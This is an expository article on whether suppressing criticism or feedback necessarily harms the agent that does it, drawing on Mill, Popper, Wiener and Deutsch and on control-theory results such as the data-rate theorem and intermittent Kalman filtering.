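# Does suppressing information blind the agent that does it? Feedback loss and performance

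## What is the claim that suppressing information harms the suppressor?

Writers on politics, management and engineering have long argued that an agent that silences critics, punishes bad news or ignores its own mistakes damages itself. An agent here is anything that pursues a goal, such as a person, a company, a government or an automatic device. For example, an engineer tells the manager of a valve factory that a new model leaks, and she blames him for the delay in front of his colleagues. At the next meeting nobody mentions leaks, and she ships the valves. W. E. Deming, the American quality consultant, made "drive out fear" one of his fourteen points for managers. The reason, according to Hall in *Psychic Drivers*, is that people learn by making mistakes, and fear of blame, humiliation or punishment stops them from learning.

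The weaker version of the claim is that suppressing information often harms the agent that does it, which few people would dispute. The stronger version is that suppression *necessarily* harms the agent, because it creates blind spots that damage the agent's performance however capable it is.

### Feedback, world models and blind spots

Feedback is information about the results of an agent's actions that returns to the agent and can change its next action. A complaint in a box that nobody opens is information but not feedback, because it cannot affect what the agent does next.

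A driver who watches the road and corrects the wheel is acting in a closed loop, using feedback. If she memorises the bends and steers with her eyes shut, she is acting in an open loop, following a plan that nothing on the road can alter. Her memory of the bends is a small world model, an internal representation of how her surroundings respond to her actions. Drivers with open eyes also use a world model, to make sense of what they see, but the driver with her eyes shut has nothing else, so she does well for as long as the road stays as she remembers it.

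A blind spot is a difference in the world that matters to the agent's goal but that the agent cannot detect from its remaining signals. The manager at her desk can no longer tell a sound valve from a leaking one. She also cannot see the colour of the engineer's notebook, but that is not a blind spot because it does not affect her goal.

### Four kinds of suppression

Suppression is any act that reduces or falsifies a flow of information. Four kinds of act fit this definition, and evidence that one is harmful does not show that the others are.

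*Closing intake* means that the agent ignores or switches off its own sources of information, as when a manager cancels pressure tests. This can happen without a deliberate decision. In his preface to Bateson's *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), Mark Engel describes a man who believes that the world's resources are infinite and cannot see his errors because he never looks for evidence of them.

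*Silencing* means the agent stops others from speaking to it or to each other. If the manager forbids her engineers to discuss leaks among themselves, she may still hear everything they would have told her directly, but she loses any repair they would have worked out together.

*Distortion* happens when a report changes on its way to the agent, usually because of what the reporter expects to gain or suffer. The engineer writes "minor seepage" for fear of the manager's temper, even though she never ordered it. She might have asked for a missing report, but a reassuring one gives her no reason to ask anything.

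*Withholding* means that the agent keeps what it knows from others, as when the manager knows about the leak and hides it from her customers. She still knows about the leak herself, so any harm to her must be indirect. For instance, customers who do not know about the leak cannot tell her where it shows up first.

### The argument in six premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Good action has to vary with certain facts about the world.
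2. The agent learns those facts through signals.
3. Suppression removes or falsifies the signals.
4. No substitute channel (another source, such as a sensor, a survey or a spy) supplies what suppression removed.
5. The agent would have acted differently if it had known the lost facts.
6. The resulting loss is larger than whatever the agent gains by suppressing.

If all six hold, the agent is worse off by its own standards. The first four are enough to leave it ignorant of something relevant. The fifth and sixth make that ignorance harmful to the agent, and people who state the argument quickly tend to leave them out.

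An example with invented figures shows how much the last three matter. Suppose that a batch of sound valves earns the factory 100 when shipped, a leaking batch loses 400, and a batch held back for repair earns 20 whether or not it leaks. One batch in ten leaks. A manager who hears nothing does best to ship everything, and averages 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50 per batch. With an honest report, she ships the sound batches and holds the leaking ones, and averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. The difference of 42 is the *value of information*, the rise in expected payoff from choosing after seeing a signal instead of before.

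Changing any one of three assumptions changes the result. If a leaking batch still earned 30, she would ship it whatever the engineer told her, and his report would be worth nothing (premise 5 fails). If word of the leaks would frighten off a lender and cost her 60 a batch, she would earn more by keeping him silent (premise 6 fails). If she installs a sensor that catches nine leaks in ten with no false alarms, she averages 87.8 without the engineer. His report then adds only 4.2, a tenth of what it was worth before, because the sensor already catches most of the leaks he would report (premise 4 nearly fails).

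The word "necessarily" therefore makes the claim very strong. All six premises would have to hold for every agent at every level of capability, so a single capable agent for whom one of them fails is a counterexample. A capable agent can also make a premise fail. It can buy sensors, hire spies, or build a better world model and infer the missing fact from the remaining signals. With enough force, it can change the world so that its actions no longer need to fit the facts. But a more capable agent also acts on a larger scale. A manager with the same sensor and a factory a hundred times the size loses 420 instead of 4.2 each time she goes without the engineer's report. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine whether suppression harms an agent more or less as it becomes more capable. How much feedback an agent needs just to keep control is a question for control theory.

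The argument only works if "costly" means costly by the agent's own goal. If the manager wants a promotion in the spring and gets it, and the valves burst in the autumn, customers are hurt and her successor takes the blame. The harm is serious, but almost none of it falls on her. This test is harder to apply to a state, which may have no single goal. Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren* ("calculating government"), argues that most of the 1960s and 1970s plans to steer society by feedback failed because people did not agree on what counted as happiness or prosperity. Anyone who says that a government harmed "itself" should say whether they mean the ruler, the officials or the population.

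### Silencing as a claim to infallibility

The best-known early version of the argument is in chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". He meant that censors settle a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not that censors think they are never wrong. If the silenced opinion is true, everyone loses the chance to correct an error, and if it is false, they lose the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from having to defend it. Mill added that the people who reject a silenced opinion lose more than the people who hold it, which is very close to saying that suppression harms the suppressor.

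Mill argued that we may rely on an opinion because it has survived every opportunity to refute it, but not if we have removed those opportunities. A censor therefore loses both the suppressed fact and the grounds for trusting whatever remains. This was his reply to the objection that governments may ban opinions they think dangerous, since they already levy taxes and wage wars on fallible judgment. Mill also held that experience alone does not correct mistakes, because people need discussion to work out what the experience means. This is a reason to doubt that other sources of information can replace discussion. The manager can learn from the factory's sensor that pressure has dropped, but not that she is testing for the wrong thing.

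Mill also addressed the case of a capable agent. He considered Marcus Aurelius as enlightened a ruler as the ancient world produced, yet Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christianity. Mill concluded that no modern persecutor should trust his own judgment more than the emperor's. This is a good argument against claims of infallibility, but it does not establish that suppression harms the suppressor. Marcus Aurelius may well have been wrong about Christianity, but he remained emperor until his death. Mill usually describes the harm as falling on mankind or posterity, and rarely considers harm to the individual censor.

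In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper considered a well-meaning dictator who wants to know whether his measures are working. Authoritarian rule discourages criticism, so he will not easily hear complaints, and without them he can hardly find out whether he is achieving his aims. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that a central planner can centralise power but not the knowledge scattered across many minds. To make people governable, the planner tries to standardise their beliefs, which destroys the means of learning what they think. On this view, planners lose more knowledge as they gain more power.

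Popper reached this strong claim by reasoning about the planner's position, not by measuring anything. His argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. If rulers can learn what people think from informers, secret surveys or the crowds at a border crossing, power and knowledge need not trade off in the way he described. Political scientists call the ruler's version of this problem the dictator's dilemma.

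### What secrecy costs the side that keeps it

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in animals and machines), applied the argument to withholding information. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (first published in 1950), he criticized the American habit of classifying military research. "Information is more a matter of process than of storage", he wrote. He argued that a country's secret discoveries lose value as the world changes, just as stockpiled weapons do. He thought having adequate knowledge was both far harder and far more important for a country than keeping an enemy from having it.

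Wiener's evidence came from his own war work. An integral equation of a type he had helped to solve turned up in three unrelated military projects. The projects were in different places and at different levels of secrecy, so they could not share results, and the solution had to be discovered, in effect, three times. Wiener estimated that this caused a delay of six months to a year, probably considerably more, and wasted a large number of expensive man-years. He judged that an enemy would have had to make very good use of the work to do as much damage.

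He made a similar point about codes, which also slow down the intended reader. A tactical message is usually stale within an hour or two, so it hardly matters if the enemy can break it in three hours. It is much more important that the officer who receives it can decode it within about two minutes.

The equation story is one anecdote, told by an opponent of secrecy, and nobody can check what an enemy would have done with the result. It does explain how withholding information can harm the agent that does it. The American war effort was one agent made of many parts, and each part that kept a secret from the others reduced the information available to the whole. Keeping information from true outsiders does not harm the agent in this way. Wiener did not say that secrecy never helps. He wrote that in a contest, keeping one's own channels open is "quite as important" as obstructing the opponent's,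 which leaves the sixth premise to be settled case by case.

### Power as being able to afford not to learn

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, turned these ideas into a theory of the state. He and Wiener were friends, and James Der Derian reports in his introduction to Alker's *The powers and pathologies of networks* (2011) that they met regularly at Deutsch's home through the 1940s and 1950s. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), Deutsch described government as a feedback loop. Receptors take in information about the surroundings, a decision centre compares it with memories of earlier actions, and the results of each new action come back through the receptors. According to Seibel, the book's central thesis is that a system with blocked or misdirected learning cannot survive in the long run.

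Deutsch treated suppression as a matter of degree. In a reprint of his essay, *The Power of Networks*, Alker quotes a later definition in which an ideology is extreme to the extent that the messages it prefers override urgent and relevant "messages from reality". By that test, a moderate nationalism still lets realistic messages reach decision-makers.

The same book contains an early objection to the claim. Deutsch defined power as "the ability to afford not to learn" (quoted in Senghaas, 2012, *Practising Politics with Alert Senses*). *Karl Deutsch* (Katzenstein, 2014) paraphrases the surrounding passage, in which power lets an agent put output before intake, so that it can talk rather than listen and follow its routines rather than change them.

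Deutsch's readers tend to treat his definition of power, being able to afford not to learn, as a warning. Senghaas takes it to mean that the powerful *believe* they do not need to learn, and Katzenstein glosses power as an inability or unwillingness to learn. Both readings describe a failing and omit the word "afford", which makes the definition a challenge to the claim that suppressing information harms the suppressor. The word implies that the powerful can withstand the consequences of not learning. A monopolist that misreads its market, for example, has a poor year where a weak firm would go bankrupt.

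"Afford" has two readings, which weaken the argument to different degrees. If power only means having the reserves to absorb mistakes, suppression still harms the monopolist, whose poor year is a loss, but the harm is no longer fatal. But Deutsch's powerful agent can also carry on with its routines while others adjust to it, as when a customer with no other supplier redesigns the pump to suit the leaking valve. The first premise then fails, because the monopolist's action no longer has to vary with the facts. Ignorance may then do the monopolist no harm at all, although the customer has to pay for a new pump.

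In Seibel's account of the book, Deutsch thought that too much concentrated power could dull a government's sensitivity to its surroundings, and that great empires may have perished from having too much power rather than too little. Deutsch also remarked that one could write the history of revolutions as a history of overthrown governments with poor internal intelligence. Senghaas lists six symptoms of failing systems from Deutsch's work, including a narrowing flow of information from outside and the failure of a system's checks on its own actions. But the first on the list is a loss of the resources needed to overcome obstacles, so a state can fail from weakness even when it is well informed.

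The management theorist Reg Revans, quoted in *The paradox of power and learning* (Lloyd, 1996), stated the long-run view as a rule that an organisation survives only if it learns at least as fast as its environment changes. If that is right, power can delay the failure of an organisation that learns too slowly, and the length of the delay depends on how fast the environment is changing and how large the organisation's reserves are. We can't estimate that delay from Deutsch's evidence, because a history of overthrown governments leaves out the ones that suppressed just as much and stayed in office. Katzenstein, a former student and an admirer, says that Deutsch's work on power never went much beyond concepts, anecdotes and readily available statistics. "In the long run" could mean ten years or three hundred, and that difference determines whether suppression harms a ruler who hopes to die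 in office.

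## How much feedback does an agent need to keep control?

Control theory is the mathematics of steering things such as ovens, ships and rockets. For a simple enough system, control theorists can calculate exactly how long an agent can go without feedback. To isolate the effect of losing feedback, suppose the agent's world model is perfect, meaning it knows the system's rules exactly and the rules never change. Without feedback, it lacks only knowledge of the system's current state.

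Let x be the distance between where the system is and where the agent wants it to be. From one step to the next,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + noise

The agent chooses the correction u(t). The noise is a fresh random push at every step, with an average of zero and a variance (average squared size) of s². If the agent does nothing, each step multiplies a deviation by a. Most of what follows depends on whether a is below 1, so that deviations shrink, or above 1, so that they grow.

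### Errors that fade and errors that grow

An agent with perfect feedback observes x and sets u(t) = −a·x(t). This cancels everything except the latest noise, so the variance of x is s² whatever the value of a.

An agent without feedback adds the same planned number whatever x is, so it can move the average of x but cannot reduce its variance. If the variance is V at one step, it is a²V + s² at the next.

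Suppose a = 0.5, as in a room that loses half its excess warmth every hour. Without feedback, the variance settles at s²/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33 s², so permanently losing all feedback raises this agent's variance by a third. If the agent gains more than that by suppressing its sources, it should suppress them. The loss is larger when errors fade more slowly (the variance settles at about 5.3 s² for a = 0.9 and 50 s² for a = 0.99), but it stays finite for any a below 1.

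When a = 1, as for a boat drifting with its engine off, old deviations neither fade nor grow, and new ones add to them. Without feedback, the variance therefore rises by s² at every step, without limit.

With a = 2, the system is like a broom balanced on a palm, where a small tilt soon becomes a large one. An uncertainty of width 1 grows to 1,024 in ten steps, even without noise. If the agent starts out knowing x exactly, noise alone produces a variance of about 350,000 s² after ten steps.

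These figures show how long power can delay failure. Ignoring noise, an agent whose reserves let it survive until its uncertainty is D times as wide as at the start lasts log D / log a steps. A thousandfold margin lasts ten steps when a = 2 and about 72 when a = 1.1. A millionfold margin lasts only twice as long, 20 steps and about 145. Reserves let an agent go without learning, as Deutsch's definition of power implies, but when errors grow, each extra step multiplies the reserves it needs by a fixed factor. The same holds for the precision needed by an agent that starts with a very precise measurement and then stops observing. When errors shrink, even a modest margin can last indefinitely.

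### The data-rate theorem

Most agents that suppress information keep some feedback, so it matters how little they need to keep control. Control theorists measure feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose a = 2, there is no noise, and the agent knows only that x lies in an interval of width 1. One bit lets the agent learn which half contains x, reducing the width to 0.5. The dynamics then double the width back to 1, and the agent's correction centres the interval on the target. One bit per step is therefore just enough to stop the uncertainty growing. With less than one bit per step on average, the interval widens faster than the agent can narrow it.

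The general result is the *data-rate theorem*. It applies to linear systems, in which each variable at the next step is a weighted sum of the present variables plus the agent's correction. Such a system has several growth factors, one for each independent direction in which it can deviate. Mathematicians call them eigenvalues and write them as λ. An agent can keep the system under control only if

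feedback per step > sum of log2|λ|, over every λ larger than 1 in size

The sum on the right is the expansion rate, which is how fast uncertainty about the uncontrolled system grows, in bits per step. For the single variable above it is log2 a, which is 1 bit when a = 2 and about 0.14 bits when a = 1.1. A system with growth factors 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. The factor of 0.5 adds nothing because deviations in that direction shrink without control.

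*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) traces the earliest versions of this result to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul, and explains the threshold with a counting argument. An agent with n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations, so it can choose among at most 2ⁿ corrections. Over T steps, an initial interval of width 1 stretches to width aᵀ. A sequence of corrections shifts the stretched interval but does not shrink it, so each sequence can bring only a piece of width 1 back to the target. The agent therefore needs at least aᵀ different sequences. If it receives R bits per step, it has at most 2ᴿᵀ, so over a long run R must be at least log₂ a.

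This argument does not depend on how the agent works out its corrections. Two agents with the same feedback can tell apart the same number of situations, even if one is much more intelligent, so intelligence does not lower the threshold. Something close to the strong claim is therefore true for an unstable linear system: any agent loses control below a certain amount of feedback. But the theorem's threshold applies to the total feedback from all sources. If a system needs 1 bit per step and the agent's sensors supply 10, the agent can silence every critic and remain in control.

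### Control just above the threshold

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent that receives one of *M* possible messages at each step, in a system whose state grows by a factor of *a* per step if left alone. It proves that with noise, the agent needs *M* to be at least ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 to keep control, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down to a whole number. One yes-or-no answer per step is enough for any *a* from 1 up to but not including 2. At *a* = 2 the agent needs three possible messages, because a single bit only offsets the expansion and leaves nothing to deal with the noise. Meeting this minimum lets the agent keep control but doesn't guarantee that it controls the system well.

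The harm from suppressing feedback depends on how much the agent had above the threshold. If each push of noise is at most B, and the M messages divide the possible range of x evenly, the agent can keep x within B/(1 − a/M) of the target. For a = 2, this limit is 3B with three messages, 2B with four (2 bits), about 1.14B with sixteen (4 bits), and B with perfect feedback. An agent that cuts its feedback from 4 bits to 2 therefore nearly doubles its worst error, and if it then cuts from 2 bits to 1, it loses control altogether.

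The range of the messages matters as well as their number. Kostina and colleagues cite an earlier result by Nair and Evans that if the noise has no upper limit, an agent whose messages have a fixed meaning eventually loses control, no matter how many bits they contain. Sooner or later a push carries x far outside the range the messages cover, and the agent cannot tell how far. A pressure gauge that stops at 10 bar has the same fault, even if it is accurate to a thousandth of a bar.

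Kostina and colleagues solve the problem without adding any bits. Their agent usually asks which side of the target x is on, but it occasionally uses its one bit to check whether x is still inside the range it has assumed. If x is outside, the agent stops correcting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds x, then resumes correcting. Under their conditions on the noise, this works for any a below 2. Reports that something is outside the assumed range take up a small share of the agent's feedback, but without them it would keep making precise corrections to the wrong estimate.

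### Observations that arrive only some of the time

Suppression can also make feedback unreliable, so that only some reports arrive. The Kalman filter is the standard method of estimating a changing state from noisy observations. *Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Sinopoli et al., 2004) applies it to an agent whose observations go missing at random, and finds a critical arrival rate below which the average squared error of the estimate grows without limit. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) notes that the Kalman filter is still the best possible estimator in this setting, so the agent could not avoid this problem by using another estimation method.

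The threshold is easy to derive for a single variable. Suppose each observation arrives with probability p and shows x exactly. When an observation is missing, the existing variance V is multiplied by a². On average, V becomes (1 − p)a²V + s². This stays bounded only if (1 − p)a² is less than 1, so p must exceed 1 − 1/a². When a = 2, more than three in four observations must arrive, while about one in six is enough when a = 1.1.

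| Growth factor a | Width after ten steps of an uncertainty of 1, without noise | Feedback must exceed (bits per step) | Share of observations arriving must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | no minimum | no minimum |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.75 |

As with bits, the average variance rises steeply near the threshold. With a = 2, it is 1.7 s² if 90% of observations arrive, 5 s² if 80% do and 25 s² if 76% do. At 75% it grows without limit. An exact observation of x contains unlimited bits, so even then the agent has far more feedback on average than the data-rate theorem requires. It fails because the observations sometimes stop for several steps in a row, and the errors grow too much in the meantime.

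Whether an agent below the threshold has lost control depends on how much worse it considers one enormous error than many small ones. Suppose that a = 2 and 60% of observations arrive, which is below the threshold. At about 94% of steps, the agent has missed no more than two observations in a row, and its error is moderate. At about one step in 9,500, it has missed at least ten in a row, and a typical error is then over a thousand times the usual size of the noise. These rare episodes make the average squared error infinite. According to *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009), the critical probability changes if one averages the size of the error instead of its square. For a = 2, the same arithmetic with a in place of a² gives a threshold of 50%, so this agent's average error is finite.

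When a system has several variables, an agent may need more observations than the fastest growth factor, λ, alone would suggest. Park and Sahai showed in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering* that the timing of the observations can cause this. If the agent observes a continuously changing system at randomly varied intervals, the threshold almost surely depends only on λ, and the agent can lose up to a share 1/λ² of its observations. For a fixed number of observations, an irregular schedule can therefore be more useful than a regular one.

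### Information about the wrong thing

The data-rate theorem assumes that the sensor measures the state perfectly and that information is lost only on the way to the agent. But the sensor itself is often the weak point. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the sensor as given and examines whether its observations contain enough information for control. It finds the same threshold, the expansion rate, but only information about the unstable part of the state counts, meaning the directions in which deviations do not fade.

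Their proof is a kind of bookkeeping. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. In a system without noise, the agent's entropy about the unstable part of the state changes at each step as follows:

entropy next step = entropy now + expansion rate − information in the latest observation

The last term measures only the information the observation adds to what the agent has already observed. If this information is less than the expansion rate on average, the entropy grows without bound. The agent then cannot keep the average size of its error bounded, because that would also bound the entropy. Random disturbances do not relax the information requirement, because adding independent noise never reduces entropy.

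Suppose a factory has a leak that doubles every week and a stock of returned valves that halves every week. A manager who receives ten bits of information a week about the returns and none about the leak cannot control the leak, and she loses little if she stops reading about the returns. The number of reports, critics or newspapers therefore does not measure how well an agent can keep control. An agent that suppresses information about one topic and collects much more about others may have more feedback in total and still lose control.

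Meeting the threshold does not guarantee success either. For systems without noise, and under some technical conditions, Li and colleagues proved that the agent's error shrinks to zero if the relevant information exceeds the expansion rate plus an extra term. This term depends on the shape of the agent's posterior, the probability distribution that describes its beliefs after an observation. It is zero for a Gaussian posterior (a bell curve) but can be positive for other shapes. For example, an agent might know that a pressure is either 1 bar or 9 bar, but not which. The possible values together cover a tiny range, so the entropy is low. But if the two are equally likely, the agent's best single estimate is 5 bar, which is always wrong by 4 bar. The proof shows only that this much information is enough, so an agent might manage with less. For sensors that respond linearly and have Gaussian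 noise, the extra term is zero, so the information only has to exceed the expansion rate.

### Replacing information with force

Agents can sometimes manage with less information by acting more forcefully. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much less. In a letter of 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

An agent's feedback is limited by the inequality ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C), where H is entropy. ΔH(closed) is the reduction in uncertainty about the system that the agent can achieve with feedback, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction it can achieve with a fixed action that ignores the state. I(X;C) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the agent's reading C contains about the state X. Each bit of information about the state lets the agent reduce uncertainty by at most one bit more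 than it could without feedback.

Their later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short derivation of the bound. The uncertainty is H(X) before the reading and, on average, H(X) − I(X;C) after it. The agent then picks the action that goes with its reading. This is now a fixed action applied to a narrower range of states, so it can remove at most ΔH(open) more. This leaves an uncertainty of at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH(open), and anyone who does not know the reading is at least that uncertain. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty from H(X) gives the bound. The argument requires ΔH(open) to be the most that a fixed action could remove from any starting distribution, because a reading can leave the agent with a distribution that suits one of its actions unusually well.

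Their example uses a single bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an agent that wants it to be 0. If the agent can only keep or flip the bit and doesn't know its value, neither action helps, because the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 afterward. If the agent knows the value, it keeps a 0 and flips a 1, which removes the whole bit of uncertainty. An agent that can also reset the bit to 0, whatever its value, achieves the same result with no information. In the formula, the reset raises ΔH(open) from 0 to 1, which makes up for the loss of one bit of I(X;C).

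The example also covers false reports, which reduce an agent's information only to the extent that the agent cannot undo the distortion. If the agent's sensor is wrong one time in ten, its reading contains only 0.53 bits, so the agent can remove only that much uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong half the time, the reading contains no information. But a sensor that is always wrong is as good as a perfect one, provided that the agent knows this and does the opposite. Li and colleagues found something similar, that a known, reversible transformation of the observations leaves the agent's information unchanged. An engineer who always writes "minor" for "severe" and "trivial" for "minor" does no damage once his manager has learned the code. But if he writes "minor seepage" for both small leaks and large ones, the manager cannot tell from the reports which leaks are large.

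"Force" here means an action's ability to bring many different states to the same result, which is what lets it replace information. A reset does this, and so does a wall that stops a vehicle wherever it was heading. In the scalar system, the data-rate theorem applies however large the correction u(t) is, because a correction shifts the whole range of possible states without narrowing it. When every available action spreads the states further apart, ΔH(open) is negative. If the range doubles at each step, ΔH(open) is −1, so the agent needs at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing, as the data-rate theorem also requires.

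Touchette and Lloyd illustrated this with a simulation of the logistic map, a simple equation whose values vary chaotically between 0 and 1. Small adjustments based on the current value held the system close to an unstable point at about 0.74. When they switched off the control after a hundred steps, the instability returned at once, so the earlier control had not made the system itself any more stable.

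### What a reset costs

When an agent resets a system, the entropy it removes has to reappear in the agent or its surroundings. Cao and Feito (2012) explain in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that, by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least k_B·T·ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An agent that uses information also has to spend this energy, because it must clear its memory before reusing it. At this level, there is no physical reason to prefer force to information or the reverse.

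For most agents, the practical loss matters much more. The manager of the valve factory has a kind of reset, because she can hold back every batch for repair, and then it no longer matters which ones leaked. With the figures used earlier, that earns her 20 a batch, while shipping everything without knowing which batches leak earns 50. If repairs become so cheap that a repaired batch earns 95, she can repair everything and earn 95, while honest reports would bring her 99.5. The value of the engineer's information falls from 42 to 4.5, because repairing every batch is now nearly as good as choosing which ones to repair.

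This makes exact one reading of Deutsch's definition of power as the ability to afford not to learn. An agent can do without learning if it has an action that produces the result it wants from any starting point, and if the resources the action uses are worth less than the information it would otherwise need. Greater capability can reduce the resources required, so the agent loses less by suppressing information. The bound does not include the further loss if the agent later needs to know about differences between starting points that the action has erased. For example, a manager who melts down and recasts every valve doesn't need to know which production line makes the bad ones. If the price of fuel triples, she will want to know, but melting the valves will have destroyed the evidence.

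The bound applies to a single action and limits how much the agent can reduce uncertainty, not how well it can achieve goals in general. When an agent acts repeatedly, according to Cao and Feito, each reading reduces the entropy only by the information it adds to earlier readings. If ten critics always make the same complaint, an agent can therefore silence nine of them without losing information, as long as the tenth is reliable. Cao and Feito describe finding limits on other measures of performance as an open problem. In the few cases that physicists have solved, how much a bit can improve performance depends on the measure. For a device that moves tiny particles in one direction by switching a force on and off, the maximum gain in power output from information is proportional to the number of bits, but the maximum gain in particle flow is proportional to the square root of that number.

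### Requisite variety

An agent also needs enough different actions to make use of what it knows. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, expressed this as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can take, or the logarithm of that number.

Ashby imagined a game in which one player chooses a disturbance and a second player, the regulator, sees it and chooses a response. A table gives the outcome for each pair. The regulator tries to keep the set of outcomes as small as possible. With nine possible disturbances and three responses, it can at best reduce the nine possible outcomes to three. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". Measured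 in bits, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

The regulator in this game has perfect information, so only its repertoire limits its control. An agent with three responses can use at most log2 3, or about 1.58, bits of information in each decision. If it already receives enough to choose the right response, suppressing any further report does not harm its performance until it acquires a fourth. Improving either feedback or repertoire does not help an agent if the other is holding it back. A government with a single policy for every kind of unrest, for example, would not do any better with more accurate reports of what each crowd wanted. It could use the reports to invent a second policy, but Ashby's game takes the list of responses as fixed.

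The law also depends on the assumption that no response is a reset, meaning one that gives the same outcome for every disturbance. In Ashby's table, no outcome appears twice under the same response, so different disturbances lead to different outcomes unless the regulator changes its response. When a reset is available, a single response can be enough to keep control, and the law does not constrain the agent.

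Ashby later worked with Roger Conant on the good regulator theorem, which concerns the agent's model of the system rather than its list of responses.

### From linear systems to firms and states

These theorems cannot be applied directly to a company or a government, so they do not show that a ruler who cuts off criticism must lose control of a complex, unstable society. They concern systems with known, fixed rules and, in most cases, linear ones. Kawan and Yüksel point out that for linear systems, what holds near one point holds everywhere, so a single theorem covers several kinds of stability. For nonlinear systems, keeping the state near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising the whole system are fundamentally different problems. Linear approximations work well for keeping the state near a point, but almost never for stabilising the whole system.

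Engineers may not know how much feedback a nonlinear system needs, even if they can simulate it completely. Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, simulated a simple walking machine with four limbs. He could calculate how fast small deviations grew, but warned that this rate was not necessarily the amount of feedback the machine needed. For instance, a walker can follow the wrong path after a fault and still be perfectly predictable.

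He could measure the effect of different kinds of feedback. In one version of the controller, each limb received a signal about the force it had produced. In the other, it received signals about the other three limbs. When only the weak central control dropped out, the two versions strayed from the path by almost the same amount, 0.63 and 0.62. The difference was much larger when one limb failed, with an error of 2.19 using each limb's own signal and 1.50 using signals from the others. This was a single simulated machine whose controllers could not learn after the fault, but it suggests that an agent that silences communication among its parts may notice no decline only because nothing has gone wrong yet.

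Real quantities also have limits. A firm's market share cannot fall below zero, and a factory cannot ship more leaking valves than it makes. In the scalar system with a = 2, the uncertainty grows without bound, but in the logistic map it stops growing once the possible values fill the interval from 0 to 1. Where there are such limits, losing feedback may mean a large but finite loss, which the agent can weigh against what it gains from suppression. The theorems are also about the long run, so the effect over a few steps can be small. If errors grow by 1% a step, an uncertainty is only about 10% wider after ten steps.

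In these theorems, sensor observations go missing by chance, and neither the noise nor the state changes because the agent has punished somebody. When people do the reporting, the messages most likely to disappear may be the ones about the fastest-growing problem. The random-loss model of Sinopoli and colleagues would then understate the damage, since an agent could receive 95% of all reports and still receive almost none about that problem.

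Applied with care, the theorems replace a general claim about suppression with specific questions about a particular firm or state: whether its uncorrected mistakes fade or grow, how quickly, what its remaining sources show about the ones that grow, and whether it has a practical action that works without knowledge of current conditions. The answers can differ between parts of the same organisation. A ministry may be able to ignore complaints about its letterhead indefinitely, but not reports of an epidemic that doubles every week. It can't look up either growth factor in advance and has to estimate it by watching what happens after its mistakes, so the reports it suppresses may be the ones it needs to learn that suppressing them is dangerous.

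## Can a good model replace feedback?

The thresholds above apply to an agent that knows the system's rules perfectly and is missing only knowledge of its current state. A defender of suppression can still argue that a capable agent needs little feedback, because it can work out what its silenced critics would have said. For example, a manager who has studied valves for ten years may know which batch will leak before the engineer does.

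A model can help such an agent get more out of the signals it still receives, as when a doctor infers an infection from a temperature. It can also replace signals altogether, as the driver's memory of the bends does. Most of the theorems about models support only the first use.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result linking control to models is the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator whose action, together with the state of a system, determines an outcome. Regulation is successful in their sense if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible, so that outcomes vary as little as they can. They proved that the simplest successful regulator takes one fixed action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby counted such a regulator as a model because it maps the system's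 states to its own actions.

The proof starts with a regulator that, in one particular state, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes an action that leads to outcome 2. Overall, outcome 1 happens 60% of the time and outcome 2 happens 40% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator chose the first action more often, so that the shares became 70% and 30%, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, which means the original regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep one of them and drop the rest.

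Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. Under the theorem's definition, a regulator counts as a model even if it merely copies its input, or if it always does the same thing and that happens to be optimal. A factory whose valves all leak has an entropy of zero, so low entropy is also not the same as success in the ordinary sense. The most serious problem here is that the proof assumes the regulator sees the true state of the system, so it cannot show that a model replaces observation.

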